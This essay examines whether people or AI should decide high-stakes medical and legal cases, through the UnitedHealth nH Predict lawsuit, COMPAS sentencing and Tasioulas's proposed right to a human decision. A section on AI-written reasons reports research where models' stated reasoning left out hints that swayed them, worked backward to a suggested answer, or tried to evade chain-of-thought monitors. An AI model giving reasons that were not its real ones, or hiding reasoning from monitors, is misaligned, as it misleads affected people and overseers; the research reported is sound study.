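# The right to a human decision: whether people or AI should decide high-stakes cases in healthcare and law

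## Who decides when AI is used in a hospital or a court

The right to a human decision is a proposed right to have certain decisions about oneself made by a person, or at least to be able to opt out of an AI decision or appeal it to a person. It concerns high-stakes decisions, which strongly affect someone's rights, duties or basic interests, such as a prison sentence or a refusal of treatment. Insurers and courts have used statistical forecasts in such decisions for years. For most of that time, nobody had much reason to ask whether software should make the final decision, because it could do only a small part of the job. The question is now a practical one because AI systems can draft a judgment, recommend a treatment, and approve or refuse a claim for care.

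### A refusal of care and a prison sentence

The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) in a federal lawsuit against UnitedHealth Group gives a family's account of how an insurer stopped covering Gene Lokken's care. Lokken, a 91-year-old Wisconsin man, fell at home in May 2022 and broke a leg and an ankle. He spent a month in a nursing facility without exercise while the bones healed, then began physical therapy. His insurer, UnitedHealth Group's subsidiary UnitedHealthcare, covered the care from July 1 to July 20 and then stopped, saying that more days in the facility were not medically necessary. His therapist's notes still recorded weakness and reduced mobility. The family appealed, lost, and paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died in July 2023.

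The lawsuit is about nH Predict, a program from the UnitedHealth subsidiary naviHealth. The program compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with the records of six million earlier patients, and forecasts how long the patient will need care and when they can go home. The plaintiffs allege that this forecast was effectively the decision. They say that managers set a target of keeping stays within 1% of the forecast and disciplined or fired employees who strayed from it.

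UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes the program differently, as an aid to planning care. According to the company, a care coordinator, typically a nurse or a physical therapist, may approve coverage but may not refuse it, and any case that could end in refusal goes to one of about 122 physicians for individual review. NaviHealth had earlier told Ross and Herman, reporters for the health news site STAT, that the tool was a guide for families and caregivers and played no part in coverage decisions. Nobody disputes that people handled the claims, but the parties disagree about whether those people decided anything.

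Wisconsin prosecutors charged Eric Loomis in 2013 over a drive-by shooting, and he pleaded no contest to stealing a car and guilty to fleeing an officer, according to MPR News' *Wisconsin Supreme Court allows offender risk test that considers gender* (2016). The judge's background report on him included scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending. The judge mentioned his high scores, along with other factors, when ruling out probation. Loomis objected that he could not challenge the scores because the program's workings were a company's trade secret.

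Loomis lost in the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). The ABA Journal's *Judges can consider predictive data on risk of reoffending in limited circumstances* explains that the court upheld his sentence because the sentencing judge had relied on other, independent factors and had said the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS. Judges in Wisconsin may therefore consider the score, but may not let it determine how severe a sentence is. They may find that limit hard to follow. The law professor Christopher Slobogin told ProPublica that, other things being equal, a high score will make the minimum sentence much less likely, even if the score comes with warnings.

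A court could give a risk score like Loomis's more influence in stages. At first, the judge weighs the score with everything else. Then the court requires written reasons from any judge who departs from it. Next, a chart converts the score and the offense into a term of years, and the judge signs the sentence. Finally, the sentence issues automatically, and the defendant can ask for a hearing. The score is the same and a judge is present at every stage, but the AI's role changes. It is an adviser as long as nothing happens to the defendant until a person decides, and it becomes the decision-maker when its output takes effect without a person deciding the case, unless someone steps in to stop it. In a case like Lokken's, the family has to step in while the nursing bill is already growing.

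### Four arrangements

1. A human decides alone. A physician reads the patient's file, or a judge reads the defendant's, and no AI output comes into it.
2. AI advises and a human decides, an arrangement also called augmentation. The system recommends, drafts or flags, and nothing takes effect until a person has made the decision. UnitedHealth says it works this way, and the Wisconsin court requires it of sentencing judges.
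3. AI decides, with a right to opt out or appeal. The output takes effect by itself, but the person affected can insist on a human decision beforehand or take the result to a human afterwards.
4. AI decides finally. The output takes effect and nobody has the power to overturn it.

Opting out and appealing are listed in the same entry, but they are very different options. Someone who opts out is never subject to the machine's decision, while someone who appeals has to live under it in the meantime and do the work of challenging it.

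Appealing a refusal under Lokken's plan could take a lot of work. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum of Law in Support of Their Motion to Dismiss* (2024) lists four levels of appeal: an independent review organization, the same organization again, an administrative law judge, and the Medicare Appeals Council, which is part of the federal government. In February 2024, more than six months after Lokken died, his case was still waiting at the fourth level. Another plaintiff, Glennette Kell, could not walk when the insurer stopped paying for her nursing care. She won her first appeal on September 27, 2023, but by her account she had received a new refusal letter the day before.

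Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, gives appeal figures for Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the US public insurance program for older people and the kind of plan Lokken had. Insurers refused 3.2 million requests for advance approval in 2023, including refusals made with and without an algorithm. Patients appealed about 12% of the refusals and won more than 80% of those appeals. Patients presumably appeal when they have a good case, so we can't conclude that 80% of all refusals were wrong. The "90% error rate" in the lawsuit against UnitedHealth has the same limitation, because it counts only the refusals that somebody challenged. The plaintiffs also say that just 0.2% of patients appeal, but that figure comes from a study of plans sold on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces, which are a different kind of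 insurance.

### The label "human in the loop"

People who defend an automated process often say that it keeps a "human in the loop", which means only that a person takes part somewhere. The phrase covers a judge who reads a COMPAS report and then thinks hard about the sentence, an appeals officer who sees one refused claim in eight, and a doctor who signs whatever the software proposes. For example, according to Potter, the plaintiffs in a separate suit against the insurer Cigna allege that a system called PxDx let company doctors refuse claims in batches, at a rate of about one a second. At that rate, the doctors would have formally decided every claim without having time to consider it.

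The label therefore applies to AI that advises, to AI that decides subject to appeal, and, where the signature is a formality, to something close to AI deciding finally. To tell these arrangements apart, one has to know more about the human overseer, the person whose job is to check the AI's output and who can reject it. The relevant facts are whether the output takes effect if the overseer does nothing, whether the overseer sees the patient's records or only the recommendation, and how much time the overseer has for each case. It also matters how often the overseer disagrees and what happens to an employee who disagrees a lot.

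The Lokken litigation has become an expensive attempt to get those facts. In a *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), Judge John Tunheim of the US District Court for the District of Minnesota dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but he let the contract claims go ahead. UnitedHealth had promised in its policy documents that "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" would make the decisions, and the court must now determine whether they did.

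On March 9, 2026, a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over records including performance evaluations and pay records for care coordinators and medical directors, and the names of those involved in refusing coverage to 300 patients, according to Becker's in *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. The order does not include the program's source code. That seems like the right priority, because the pay records might show whether employees could ignore the program's forecasts without losing pay, while the code would show how the program makes them.

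The magistrate judge also pointed to a 2024 Senate investigation, which found that the insurer's refusal rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict (ArentFox Schiff, *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*). This suggests that the program increased refusals but doesn't establish it, because naviHealth took over managing these claims in July 2019, the same month the program came into use, and either change could have caused the rise. UnitedHealth has since reviewed its own medical policies, but Pifer Parduhn (2026), in *UnitedHealth audit of insurer policies ducks question of denials*, reports that the review covered how the company develops its criteria and not how it applies them, so it did not address who decides claims.

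### Results, process, and who has to answer

Suppose nH Predict forecast recovery better than physicians do, and fewer patients went home too early as a result. That improvement would be an example of outcome value, which is whatever is good about a decision because of its result, such as accuracy, consistency, speed or low cost.

Process value is whatever is good about the way someone reaches a decision, apart from the result. In an interview in Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas gives the example of trial by jury, which he says people support even if a panel of experts would return better verdicts. Anyone who cares only about outcomes should want to replace juries once experts prove more accurate. Most people would hesitate to do so because they value the process.

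One part of process value is explainability, the availability of reasons that the affected person can understand, that justify the decision, and that actually produced it. When UnitedHealth rejected Lokken's appeal, it wrote that he had no acute medical issues, since he could feed himself and needed little help with washing and grooming. Anyone can understand that explanation, but if UnitedHealth refused because of the forecast, as his family believes, its letter left out the actual reason.

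Answerability is also different from liability. A person is answerable for a decision if they made it, can stand behind it, and can be asked to justify it. Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or to face a penalty for it. After each refusal, Mrs. Kell asked UnitedHealth for the name of the doctor who had decided that she no longer needed care. She says the company would not give it. If she wins in court, UnitedHealth will pay her, but she may still never learn who thought she was fit to go home. The company would then be liable without anyone being answerable to her. A sentencing judge is answerable without being liable, because the judge gives reasons in open court, under their own name, and American law protects judges from damages suits over their rulings.

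### Different kinds of decision

"Should AI make medical decisions?" is at least four questions, and "should AI judge?" is at least four more.

| Kind of decision | What someone has to settle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | What is wrong with the patient? | Lokken's fractures |
| Choice of treatment | Which care suits this patient and the patient's aims? | Physical therapy in a nursing facility |
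| Allocation of scarce care | Who comes first when there is not enough? | The last bed in an intensive care unit |
| Coverage | Does the insurer have to pay? | The refusal of July 20, 2022 |
| Prediction of risk | How likely is this person to offend again? | Loomis's COMPAS scores |
| Finding of facts | What happened? | Whether a man who fired a gun was defending himself |
| Application of law | What offense, if any, do those facts amount to? | Whether the shooting was manslaughter |
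| Sentencing | What should the punishment be? | The length of the prison term |

*AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer’s sentencing unfair* (Brown, 2026) describes an Arizona case in which a jury rejected the defendant's claim of self-defense and convicted him of manslaughter. AI played no part in either step. At sentencing, the victim's family played an AI-generated video in which the dead man appeared to forgive his killer. The judge praised it as genuine and imposed a sentence of 10.5 years. In September 2026, the state's court of appeals upheld the conviction but threw out the sentence because the judge had relied on words the victim never spoke. AI entered the case as evidence and did not advise the judge or decide anything, so requiring a human to decide does not guarantee that AI has not shaped the decision.

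The Lokken and Loomis cases share a weakness, because both used a forecast to help make a different kind of decision. The program in Lokken's case forecasts how many days of care a patient will need, but the coverage rule depends on whether the patient needs skilled care every day that in practice only a facility can provide. COMPAS forecasts reoffending, but a sentence also has to reflect what the defendant did. Even a perfectly accurate forecast cannot settle either decision by itself.

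Diagnoses are also easier to check afterwards than prison sentences. A biopsy or the course of the illness often shows whether a diagnosis was right, but no later event can prove that 10.5 years was the correct sentence. It is therefore fairly clear what it means for AI to be better at diagnosis, but much less clear what it means for AI to be better at sentencing. Someone could reasonably want AI to diagnose patients but never to sentence defendants.

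### AI in both fields in late 2026

AI can now attempt every task in the table, and it is still improving. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, revised this year, notes that machine-learning systems have often gone from a tenth of human performance to beyond it within a few years. American health insurers already use such tools. UnitedHealth, Humana and Cigna, three of the country's largest insurers, were all defending lawsuits over algorithmic refusals in September 2026, according to Potter, a critic of the industry. Medicare Advantage plans alone made nearly 50 million advance-approval decisions in 2023. The law firm ArentFox Schiff notes that nH Predict predates today's chatbots and agents (systems that carry out whole tasks by themselves), and it expects more disputes as insurers use agents in coverage decisions. Courts have been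 more cautious, though risk scores are used to advise judges and AI-made material appears in evidence. India, which has a backlog of more than 56 million court cases, decided in June 2026 that AI would not judge them, according to the blogger rawveg (2026) in *Fifty-Seven Million Cases*.

There are three main positions on who should decide. Tasioulas holds that people have a qualified human right to a human decision in certain consequential cases. He sees this as primarily a right to have a human make the initial decision, and only secondarily a right to appeal to one. Others hold that the person or the machine should decide, whichever is more accurate. A third group wants AI to advise and a human to decide.

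## Tasioulas's argument for a human right to a human decision

### What the right requires

Tasioulas set out the right most precisely in *AI Ethics with Aristotle*, a white paper with Josiah Ober, a Stanford scholar of ancient and modern politics (Ober and Tasioulas 2024). The paper covers high-stakes decisions in general, such as hiring someone, sending a criminal to prison, deciding who gets a loan or welfare benefits, admitting someone to a university, and deciding who comes first for medical treatment. Ober and Tasioulas propose that AI must not make some high-stakes decisions at all. It may make others, but the person affected must be able either to opt out in favor of a human decision or to appeal to a human afterwards.

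Ober and Tasioulas argue that ignoring these requirements is not only wrong but also wrongs the person whose case is being decided. A hospital that wastes money acts wrongly without wronging any particular patient. If there is a human right to a human decision, each person has a claim to one in their own case, and a bank that ignores this claim wrongs the applicant even if it was correct to refuse the loan. Ober and Tasioulas also want this moral right to be the basis for a new right in international law.

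Appeals matter more in the white paper than in Tasioulas's earlier interview with Schmidt Sciences, where he tied the right to the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum's thesis that there are some decisions computers should never make. The difference matters in Gene Lokken's case, which his family could take to an administrative law judge. Even if nH Predict made the decision, UnitedHealth therefore arguably met the least demanding version of the right. Ober and Tasioulas don't say how quick or cheap an appeal has to be, and without such a condition the right would have done little for Lokken.

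The white paper cites a longer treatment by Tasioulas, "A Human Right to a Human Decision", as forthcoming, but it does not seem to have been published. His page at Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, *John Tasioulas*, lists another forthcoming essay but not this one, and the *Publications* list of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, which runs into 2026, does not include it either. For the philosophical groundwork, readers have to rely on his earlier chapter on judges, *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* (2023), which he presented again at an Australian Academy of Law event in September 2025.

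### From the rule of law to rational autonomy

In that chapter, Tasioulas asks whether AI could replace appeal judges, whose main job is to apply the law to a given set of facts. He begins with three fears that Lord Sales, a UK Supreme Court judge, described in a 2019 lecture: that AI judges would not be democratically accountable, that they could not practice equity, which means relaxing a rule where applying it rigidly would be unjust, and that they would not respond to pleas for mercy.

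Tasioulas then sets all three fears aside. He has defended equity and mercy elsewhere, but philosophers disagree about whether they belong in a courtroom. Kant called equity "a mute divinity that must not be heard" and thought mercy toward offenders was, with a narrow exception, the highest injustice. Tasioulas would rather test AI on consistency in applying the law, the value it has the best chance of serving.

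For the same reason, he adopts a "thin" account of the rule of law, which covers only the form and procedure of law and leaves out democracy and human rights. He takes its content from the legal philosopher Lon Fuller's eight principles. Laws must be general, announced in advance, not retroactive, clear, free of contradictions, possible to obey and reasonably stable, and officials must act as the law says. Fuller called the last of these congruence. A thicker account would add requirements and so be harder for AI to satisfy. Tasioulas also thinks that thick accounts make the rule of law just another name for justice or good government.

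AI looks promising on congruence. Human judges can be tired, prejudiced, corrupt, ignorant or afraid, and any of these can lead them away from the law. The legal scholars Eugene Volokh and Richard Susskind accordingly want to assess AI judges by their results. But a decision can match the law without anyone having followed the law. A judge who tossed a coin would sometimes reach the lawful verdict. If all that matters is the match, the case for AI judges depends on how often they get the answer right. Tasioulas argues that it also matters how the judge got there. His argument goes roughly like this:

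1. Human beings have rational autonomy. They can step back from their desires and habits, weigh the reasons for and against an action, and act on their own judgment of what is right.
2. The rule of law is valuable mainly because it respects this capacity. People can take a clear, stable and public law into account when they decide what to do.
3. Their planning is worth little if officials then decide by some other standard, so respect for rational autonomy requires congruence.
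4. Full respect also depends on how officials reach a decision. They should give the reasons that produced it, answer for it, and deal with the person in front of them as a fellow reasoner.
5. AI lacks rational autonomy and can't fully do these things.
6. A court that replaces its judges with AI therefore loses part of the rule of law, even if every decision is correct.

Volokh would reject step 4. In support of it, Tasioulas argues that someone looking for a life partner has reason to make their own choice, even if a parent or a government data analyst would choose better. This shows that people can care about how a decision is made. It is a weaker guide to courts, though, because someone else decides a litigant's case, whether that is a human or an AI, and we still need to know why the human is better.

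Step 5 rests partly on the AI researcher Stuart Russell's picture of future general AI, which pursues whatever goal its makers gave it, such as maximizing the number of paper clips, without evaluating whether the goal is worth pursuing. Today's language models readily discuss the merits of a goal, but this doesn't show that they can commit themselves to one. Tasioulas has this kind of commitment in mind when he turns to answerability.

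### Four worries about explanations

Judges normally give reasons, and Tasioulas thinks these help the losing side understand what the decision means, check it against the law, challenge it if it is wrong, and tell whether the judge listened to their arguments. He has four worries about whether AI could do the same.

An explanation may be unavailable. A company may keep its method secret, as the maker of COMPAS did, and an agency might do the same to stop people from gaming the program. With deep learning, in which a system adjusts a vast number of internal settings as it learns from data, even the designers may be unable to work out why the system reached a result.

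Or the explanation exists, but only a specialist in machine learning could follow it, which is no use to an ordinary litigant.

The explanation for an AI system's answer may also be of the wrong kind. One image classifier learned to tell wolves from huskies by checking for snow. Its answers could be right nearly every time, but snow is not a good reason for them. (The computer scientists Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin built in this flaw deliberately to see whether people would notice it, so the example shows what can go wrong, not how often it does.) Lex Machina reportedly predicts the results of American patent lawsuits more accurately than patent lawyers do, using data about more than 100,000 past cases, such as the names of the judges and law firms and the value of the claims. That might make it an excellent guide to whether to sue, but a judge couldn't justify a ruling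 by citing the losing party's choice of law firm.

Finally, the system may offer a good legal justification that had nothing to do with its decision. In some setups, one system makes the decision and a separate one writes the explanation. Tasioulas regards such a justification as a kind of fool's gold. Volokh accepts it. His AI judge has to give reasons that support its ruling, but they need not be the reasons it ruled that way.

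### Language models that write their own reasons

Tasioulas was mostly discussing systems that sort and predict. A language model deciding an appeal would write a judgment in plain English, with the rules, the facts and an argument connecting them. A litigant could read this explanation, and it is the kind that could justify a decision. The remaining worry is whether the stated reasons were the real ones, which researchers have found ways to test.

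Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint in the prompt, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favored answer A. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In the other cases, the reasoning left out something that had affected the answer. A judge would be doing the same by justifying a ruling with sound contract law, without mentioning that it would have gone the other way if a less famous law firm had signed the brief.

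Lindsey and colleagues, also at Anthropic, instead looked inside a model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). When the model added 36 and 59, one part of it estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done this, the model described carrying the one, as taught in school. The researchers also gave it a calculation that was too hard for it, along with an answer suggested by a user. The model worked backward from that answer to find an intermediate figure that would lead to it, then presented the steps in the usual order. In *Commentary on John Tasioulas, The Rule of Algorithm* (2025), Kristina Stern, a judge on the New South Wales Court of Appeal, describes judging as reasoning toward a conclusion and not back from it. The model failed to reason this way on the harder calculation.

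Other evidence is more encouraging. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that models have trouble hiding their reasoning when a task is too hard to do without writing out the steps. The written steps are then part of how the model reaches its answer. A complicated appeal might require such steps, though a multiple-choice question often doesn't. None of these experiments involved real judgments, and newer models have since replaced all the ones tested. The experiments support Tasioulas's worry about particular systems, which better training might fix, but they don't show that AI can never give its real reasons.

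AI even has an advantage here, because a court could run the same appeal a hundred times, changing only the name of the law firm, to see whether the result changed. Nobody can test a judge that way. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that algorithms are in some respects less of a black box than people are. Tasioulas replies that access to an explanation is little comfort if it is the wrong kind of explanation. This is a good objection to Lex Machina, but a weaker one to a system that gives legal reasons and reaches the same result whichever law firm is named.

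Keeping a human judge doesn't necessarily solve the problem. According to Stern, some Chinese courts use an AI platform called Phoenix to draft judgments that a judge reviews and signs, and by one report it has handled more than 15,000 cases. If the judge signs because the draft looks fine, the reasons in it didn't cause the decision any more than they would have if Phoenix had issued the judgment itself.

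### Afrouzi's syntax monster

Tasioulas's worry about reasons might no longer apply if better training could fix the problem. Amin Ebrahimi Afrouzi of Yale Law School offers an argument meant to hold however good AI gets. In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* (2024), Afrouzi imagines two creatures that always predict a human judge's rulings word for word. The Martian does it by tracking every particle in the universe, and the syntax monster by finding statistical patterns in legal texts. Afrouzi then imagines people handing their courts over to these creatures.

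Suppose the ruling is that Tom must pay Chris ten shillings, and Tom asks why. The Martian can only reply that particles were in a certain arrangement, and the monster can only reply that certain strings of letters tend to follow others. Neither answer is an attempt to justify making Tom pay. If a human judge said that she had ruled against him because she had missed lunch, Tom could reasonably dismiss the ruling and keep his money. Afrouzi requires the judge's reasons to be an attempt to justify the ruling, even if they fail to do so.

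By contrast, the monster could take over an economist's forecasting without any loss, because the economist's forecasts also rest on causes and correlations, and nobody expects them to justify anything. Afrouzi concludes that AI judges would have the monster's problem as long as they work by correlation, even if no one could tell their judgments from a human's.

The weak point is the move from the monster to real systems. We know that the monster has only patterns of text to go on because Afrouzi stipulated it. If a language model were asked why Tom should pay, its answer would mention the debt. Afrouzi would presumably reply that this is just more predicted text, but that is a claim about what happens inside the model, which stipulation can't settle. Lindsey and colleagues found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku gave the capital of the state containing Dallas, it first represented Texas internally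 and then reached Austin. When they replaced the representation of Texas with one of California, the output changed to Sacramento. This is far simpler than weighing legal reasons, but it involves more than matching strings of letters. The Martian could also give a complete physical account of a human judge, and we wouldn't conclude from it that she had no reasons.

### Answerability and reciprocity

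Tasioulas allows that some AI systems might meet the demand for explainability. An old-fashioned expert system, for instance, follows rules that its makers can state in ordinary language, so the legal justification for a result could also be what produces it. He thinks such a system would still fall short, because no one would be answerable for the decision in the way a judge is.

A judge commits to following the law at all, to making decisions that match it, and to a particular ruling as what the law requires. Because the judge could have chosen otherwise on each of these, a litigant can hold the judge responsible for the result. Tasioulas thinks an AI system can't take responsibility for its decisions because it can't consider whether to commit itself to the legal system. The people who designed and adopted the system are responsible for doing so, but he considers that responsibility more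 distant than a judge's responsibility for a particular ruling.

Tasioulas's evidence that people value a human decision for its own sake is that they seem to value it even when they lose. Litigants want their day in court when their chances are poor. The psychologist Mandeep Dhami says the offenders she has worked with prefer a human judge to an algorithm, even though they know the human might make more mistakes. Dhami herself would choose the algorithm. Tasioulas sides with the offenders and thinks they are noticing something real about being respected. But they may hope that a human will be easier to persuade, which would also fit what Dhami reports but wouldn't support his argument.

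A human decision doesn't guarantee answerability either. If a physician did refuse Mrs. Kell's care, that physician was unnamed, and so gave her little of what Tasioulas thinks a human decision is supposed to provide.

The third value is reciprocity. Citizens plan their lives around the law, and officials commit themselves to applying that same law, so each side uses its reason and recognizes that the other does too. Tasioulas thinks a trial shows this best. The parties argue that they followed the law, and the judge responds to their arguments in the judgment. Tasioulas regards the jury as a way of extending this reciprocity to people with no legal training.

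Stern points out that juries are awkward for Tasioulas's argument, because they give no reasons and nobody can check whether they followed the judge's directions. If explanations and dialogue make a decision respectful, jury verdicts should outrage us, yet the public accepts them. Stern therefore suggests that the problem with AI may be that it completely lacks the human and moral setting we associate with justice.

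### Plato's two doctors

Tasioulas opens his chapter with a passage from Plato's *Laws* that links the argument about courts to medicine. Plato describes two kinds of doctor. The slave doctor, who mostly treats slaves, rushes from one patient to the next, prescribes by trial and error, and neither explains nor listens. The free doctor studies the origin of the disease, talks with the patient and the patient's friends, teaches them and learns from them, and prescribes nothing until the patient agrees.

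Plato wanted lawmakers to behave like the free doctor and explain their laws in a preamble. Tasioulas notes that the slave doctor, who learns by trial and error and by copying the free doctor's prescriptions, works rather like a machine-learning system trained on a large dataset. The free doctor illustrates all three values in medicine. He can explain the treatment because he understands the disease, he has to earn the patient's consent, and he works out the cure with the patient.

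Both of Plato's doctors are human, however. The slave doctor could behave better but doesn't, whereas Tasioulas thinks AI is incapable of doing so. A patient may find it hard to see the difference. If the allegations in the Cigna lawsuit are true, the doctors in that case behaved much like the slave doctor. By contrast, a patient can question a language model about a diagnosis for an hour without being hurried. A machine can therefore provide much of what Plato admired in the free doctor and what patients often don't get from human doctors.

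Tasioulas doesn't discuss how patient consent complicates the argument. When a competent patient agrees to a treatment, the patient is the human who makes the final decision. An AI that recommends surgery to someone who can refuse it is an adviser, however good its advice. The right to a human decision matters most when somebody else decides what happens to the patient, as when a hospital allocates its last intensive care bed or an insurer refuses to pay. The white paper's one medical example, priority for treatment, is such a decision.

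### Solidarity and mercy

The arguments from answerability and reciprocity depend on AI lacking rational autonomy. Ober and Tasioulas think the prospect of AI acquiring it is far-fetched, but they argue that even if an AI system were conscious and could do everything the human mind can do, a defendant who came before it would still lose what they call solidarity.

They start from the Aristotelian view that human morality grows out of human nature. People are reasoners, but they are also animals who get ill, need each other and die, and this affects what they have reason to do. An AI judge might try sympathetically to understand us, as we do with animals, but it would not share our condition.

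Ober and Tasioulas's main example is mercy. A judge who reduces a sentence because the offender suffered an abusive childhood may be moved by the thought that it could have been her. An AI judge could impose the same sentence, but it could not have that thought because it was never a child. Ober and Tasioulas conclude that the two sentences would mean different things. The Arizona manslaughter case offers some support for the general idea, because forgiveness has to come from the person who was wronged, and an AI-generated video of the victim was no substitute for him.

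Tasioulas's 2024 argument doesn't depend on any weakness in AI, which makes it attractive now that so many of those weaknesses are disappearing. But it reintroduces mercy, which he left out in 2023 because its place in the courtroom is so disputed. Anyone who agrees with Kant that judges should not show mercy won't be persuaded by the claim that AI can't show it properly.

People who favor mercy also disagree about what it is. *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a University of Connecticut School of Law talk, treated mercy as undeserved by definition and beyond what legal rules can fully explain, which would make it far harder to automate than justice. Tasioulas thinks that mercy is a response to reasons and can be written into law, as when sentencing guidelines count an offender's repentance in favor of leniency. On his view, AI could presumably learn when mercy is called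 for but would lack the fellow feeling.

The value of that feeling of solidarity must depend on the decision. A person facing ten years in prison plausibly wants to be sentenced by someone who understands what it means to lose ten years of life. A loan officer who runs an application through a credit formula shows the applicant no solidarity, and few applicants would notice if the formula were used without the officer. Ober and Tasioulas's list includes both loans and prison sentences, but the argument from solidarity is much stronger for prison sentences.

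### Values that no single scale can rank

Ober and Tasioulas also dispute the claim that AI would produce better results. Its training data may be biased. Judges who no longer decide cases may lose the skill to tell when AI has decided one badly, and the public may come to see the courts as a place where things simply happen to people. Ober and Tasioulas admit that arguments like these largely depend on how good the AI is. In 2024 they wrote that no system was close to satisfying a panel of legal experts, and they expected that AI might improve a lot.

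One of their arguments about results would still hold after this improvement. Sentencing involves conflicting values, such as justice and mercy, and there may be no single best way to balance them. In that case, there is no single correct sentence for AI to find, and reformers who want to reduce noise, or unwanted variation between decisions in similar cases, may be trying to remove legitimate differences. In an earlier essay, *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics* (2022), Tasioulas attacked what he calls the optimizing mindset of computer scientists and economists.

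The philosopher Ruth Chang, whose essay "Human in the Loop!" Ober and Tasioulas cite, has a related view. She argues that two options can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better than the other but they aren't equally good. Suppose a judge can't decide between five years in prison and three years followed by long supervision. If the two sentences were equally good, slightly improving one, say by adding a useful training course, would settle the matter. Often it doesn't, so they weren't equally good. Chang thinks that people resolve such hard choices by committing themselves to one side. A machine that scores every option will always find a winner or a tie, so it will never detect a hard choice. She wants machines to recognize such cases and bring in a human.

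This is a good argument against sentencing by score. It doesn't apply to all AI, since a system could list the conflicting values and report that none outweighs the others. Tasioulas has worked with computer scientists on a system called Kaleido, which tries to take account of the different values that bear on a moral question. Even if there is no single right answer, it doesn't follow that a human should choose. If five years and three years are both acceptable, a defendant who gets five may well ask why the man in the next courtroom got three, and saying that the judge committed herself to five is not much of a reply. Tasioulas seemed to recognize this problem in 2023, when he called it a delicate question whether such differences are a moral defect and, for the sake of argument, counted them against human judges.

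### Real judges and ideal ones

Critics can object that Tasioulas compares real AI with idealized judges. Actual judges may not know why they decided as they did, and may write their reasons afterwards to fit a conclusion they had already reached. Many litigants never get anything like a dialogue with the judge. The law professor Aziz Huq raises the problem of judges' opaque reasoning, and Stern adds the problem of political influence. Where a government pressures its courts, or where judges have party loyalties, even a well-meaning judge's written reasons may leave out part of what drove the decision. AI might compare better with judges in such a country than with an independent judiciary. But Stern adds that a government or a company could also influence the AI, and that judges would probably not understand the system well enough to notice.

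Tasioulas has two replies. First, he argues that people can interpret one another because they share a human nature, so a judge's mind is not opaque to us in the way an algorithm is. Second, even if judges often fall short, human judging at least makes real reasons, answerability and reciprocity possible. He thinks it is therefore appropriate to place this kind of hope in human judging, but not in AI.

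The reply about hope is stronger for a court system than for a person. A country that keeps human judges can train them better, give them more time and require fuller reasons, and it may lose that chance if it hands the work to machines. But Tasioulas defends a right that each individual holds. A defendant whose judge spends four minutes on the file and signs a standard form has received a human decision but almost none of what was supposed to make it valuable, and the fact that the judge could have done better is little comfort. If the possibility of a better decision is what counts, the right ought to include whatever makes that possibility real, such as enough time to read the file and reasons that address the case.

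It is also not obvious that this is impossible for AI. The experiments on stated reasons make explainability look like an engineering problem on which researchers can measure progress. Tasioulas's argument is stronger for answerability and solidarity, where nobody has proposed a comparable test.

### How far the right extends

Ober and Tasioulas say that their considerations are not a conclusive defense of the right and don't yield a precise list of the decisions it covers. They want democratic publics to work out the details with experts in law, medicine and education, and they expect that different cultures may reasonably arrive at different lists. They don't want a blanket ban on AI judges, although they think AI in the courts should mostly assist people and not replace them.

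Tasioulas is just as cautious in the 2023 chapter. He argues that the value of a human process has to be weighed against better and faster decisions, one proposal at a time, and that the result may depend on the area of law, the resources available and the local culture. A human process can lose some or all of its value if the decisions are systematically wrong or the law itself is grossly unjust. The benefits of better and faster decisions could be large, because Brazil alone had a backlog of about 100 million cases when he was writing. A person who waits ten years for a hearing also goes without an explanation, an answerable judge and dialogue during that time.

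This weighing raises a doubt about calling it a right, because we usually expect a right to withstand at least some gains in efficiency. Ober and Tasioulas call theirs "qualified" but don't say how large a gain in accuracy or speed would override it. The gain might have to be very large for a prison sentence, while almost any gain might be enough for a small loan, in which case the applicant would have little more than a preference for a human decision.

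In the abstract of a talk on the same right, listed on OxTalks, Oxford University's events site, the speaker considers three ways to justify it: human dignity, the wish to be judged by someone who can grasp and explain moral reasons, and democratic values. The speaker concludes that the right can be justified, but that the justification is surprisingly complicated and broader principles of justice may often achieve more than an individual right. Lokken's case fits that last suggestion fairly well. A rule requiring insurers to keep paying until an appeal was over would probably have helped his family more than a guarantee that a person had signed the refusal.

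## The argument that the better decision-maker should decide

If a program like nH Predict did forecast recovery better than physicians, a law that required a physician to decide every patient's case would send more patients home too early. People who put outcome value first would call that a bad law. They would choose between a person and a machine the way a hospital chooses between two blood tests, by finding out which one is right more often.

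### Volokh's test for an AI judge

In *Chief Justice Robots*, Volokh (2019) proposes a contest to determine whether an AI system is good enough to be a judge. He calls it the Modified John Henry Test, after the railroad worker in the folk song who raced a steam drill. A program and, say, ten average judges write opinions in the same ten cases. A panel of experts, such as retired judges, evaluates the opinions without knowing who or what wrote them. The program passes if it does at least as well as the average human contestant.

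A program only has to match the average judge, because a court system would be using it to replace ordinary judges. In the song, John Henry beats the steam drill, but the railroad could never have hired a whole team of workers like him. The standard is higher for more senior jobs, so a program considered for the Supreme Court would have to match experienced appellate judges.

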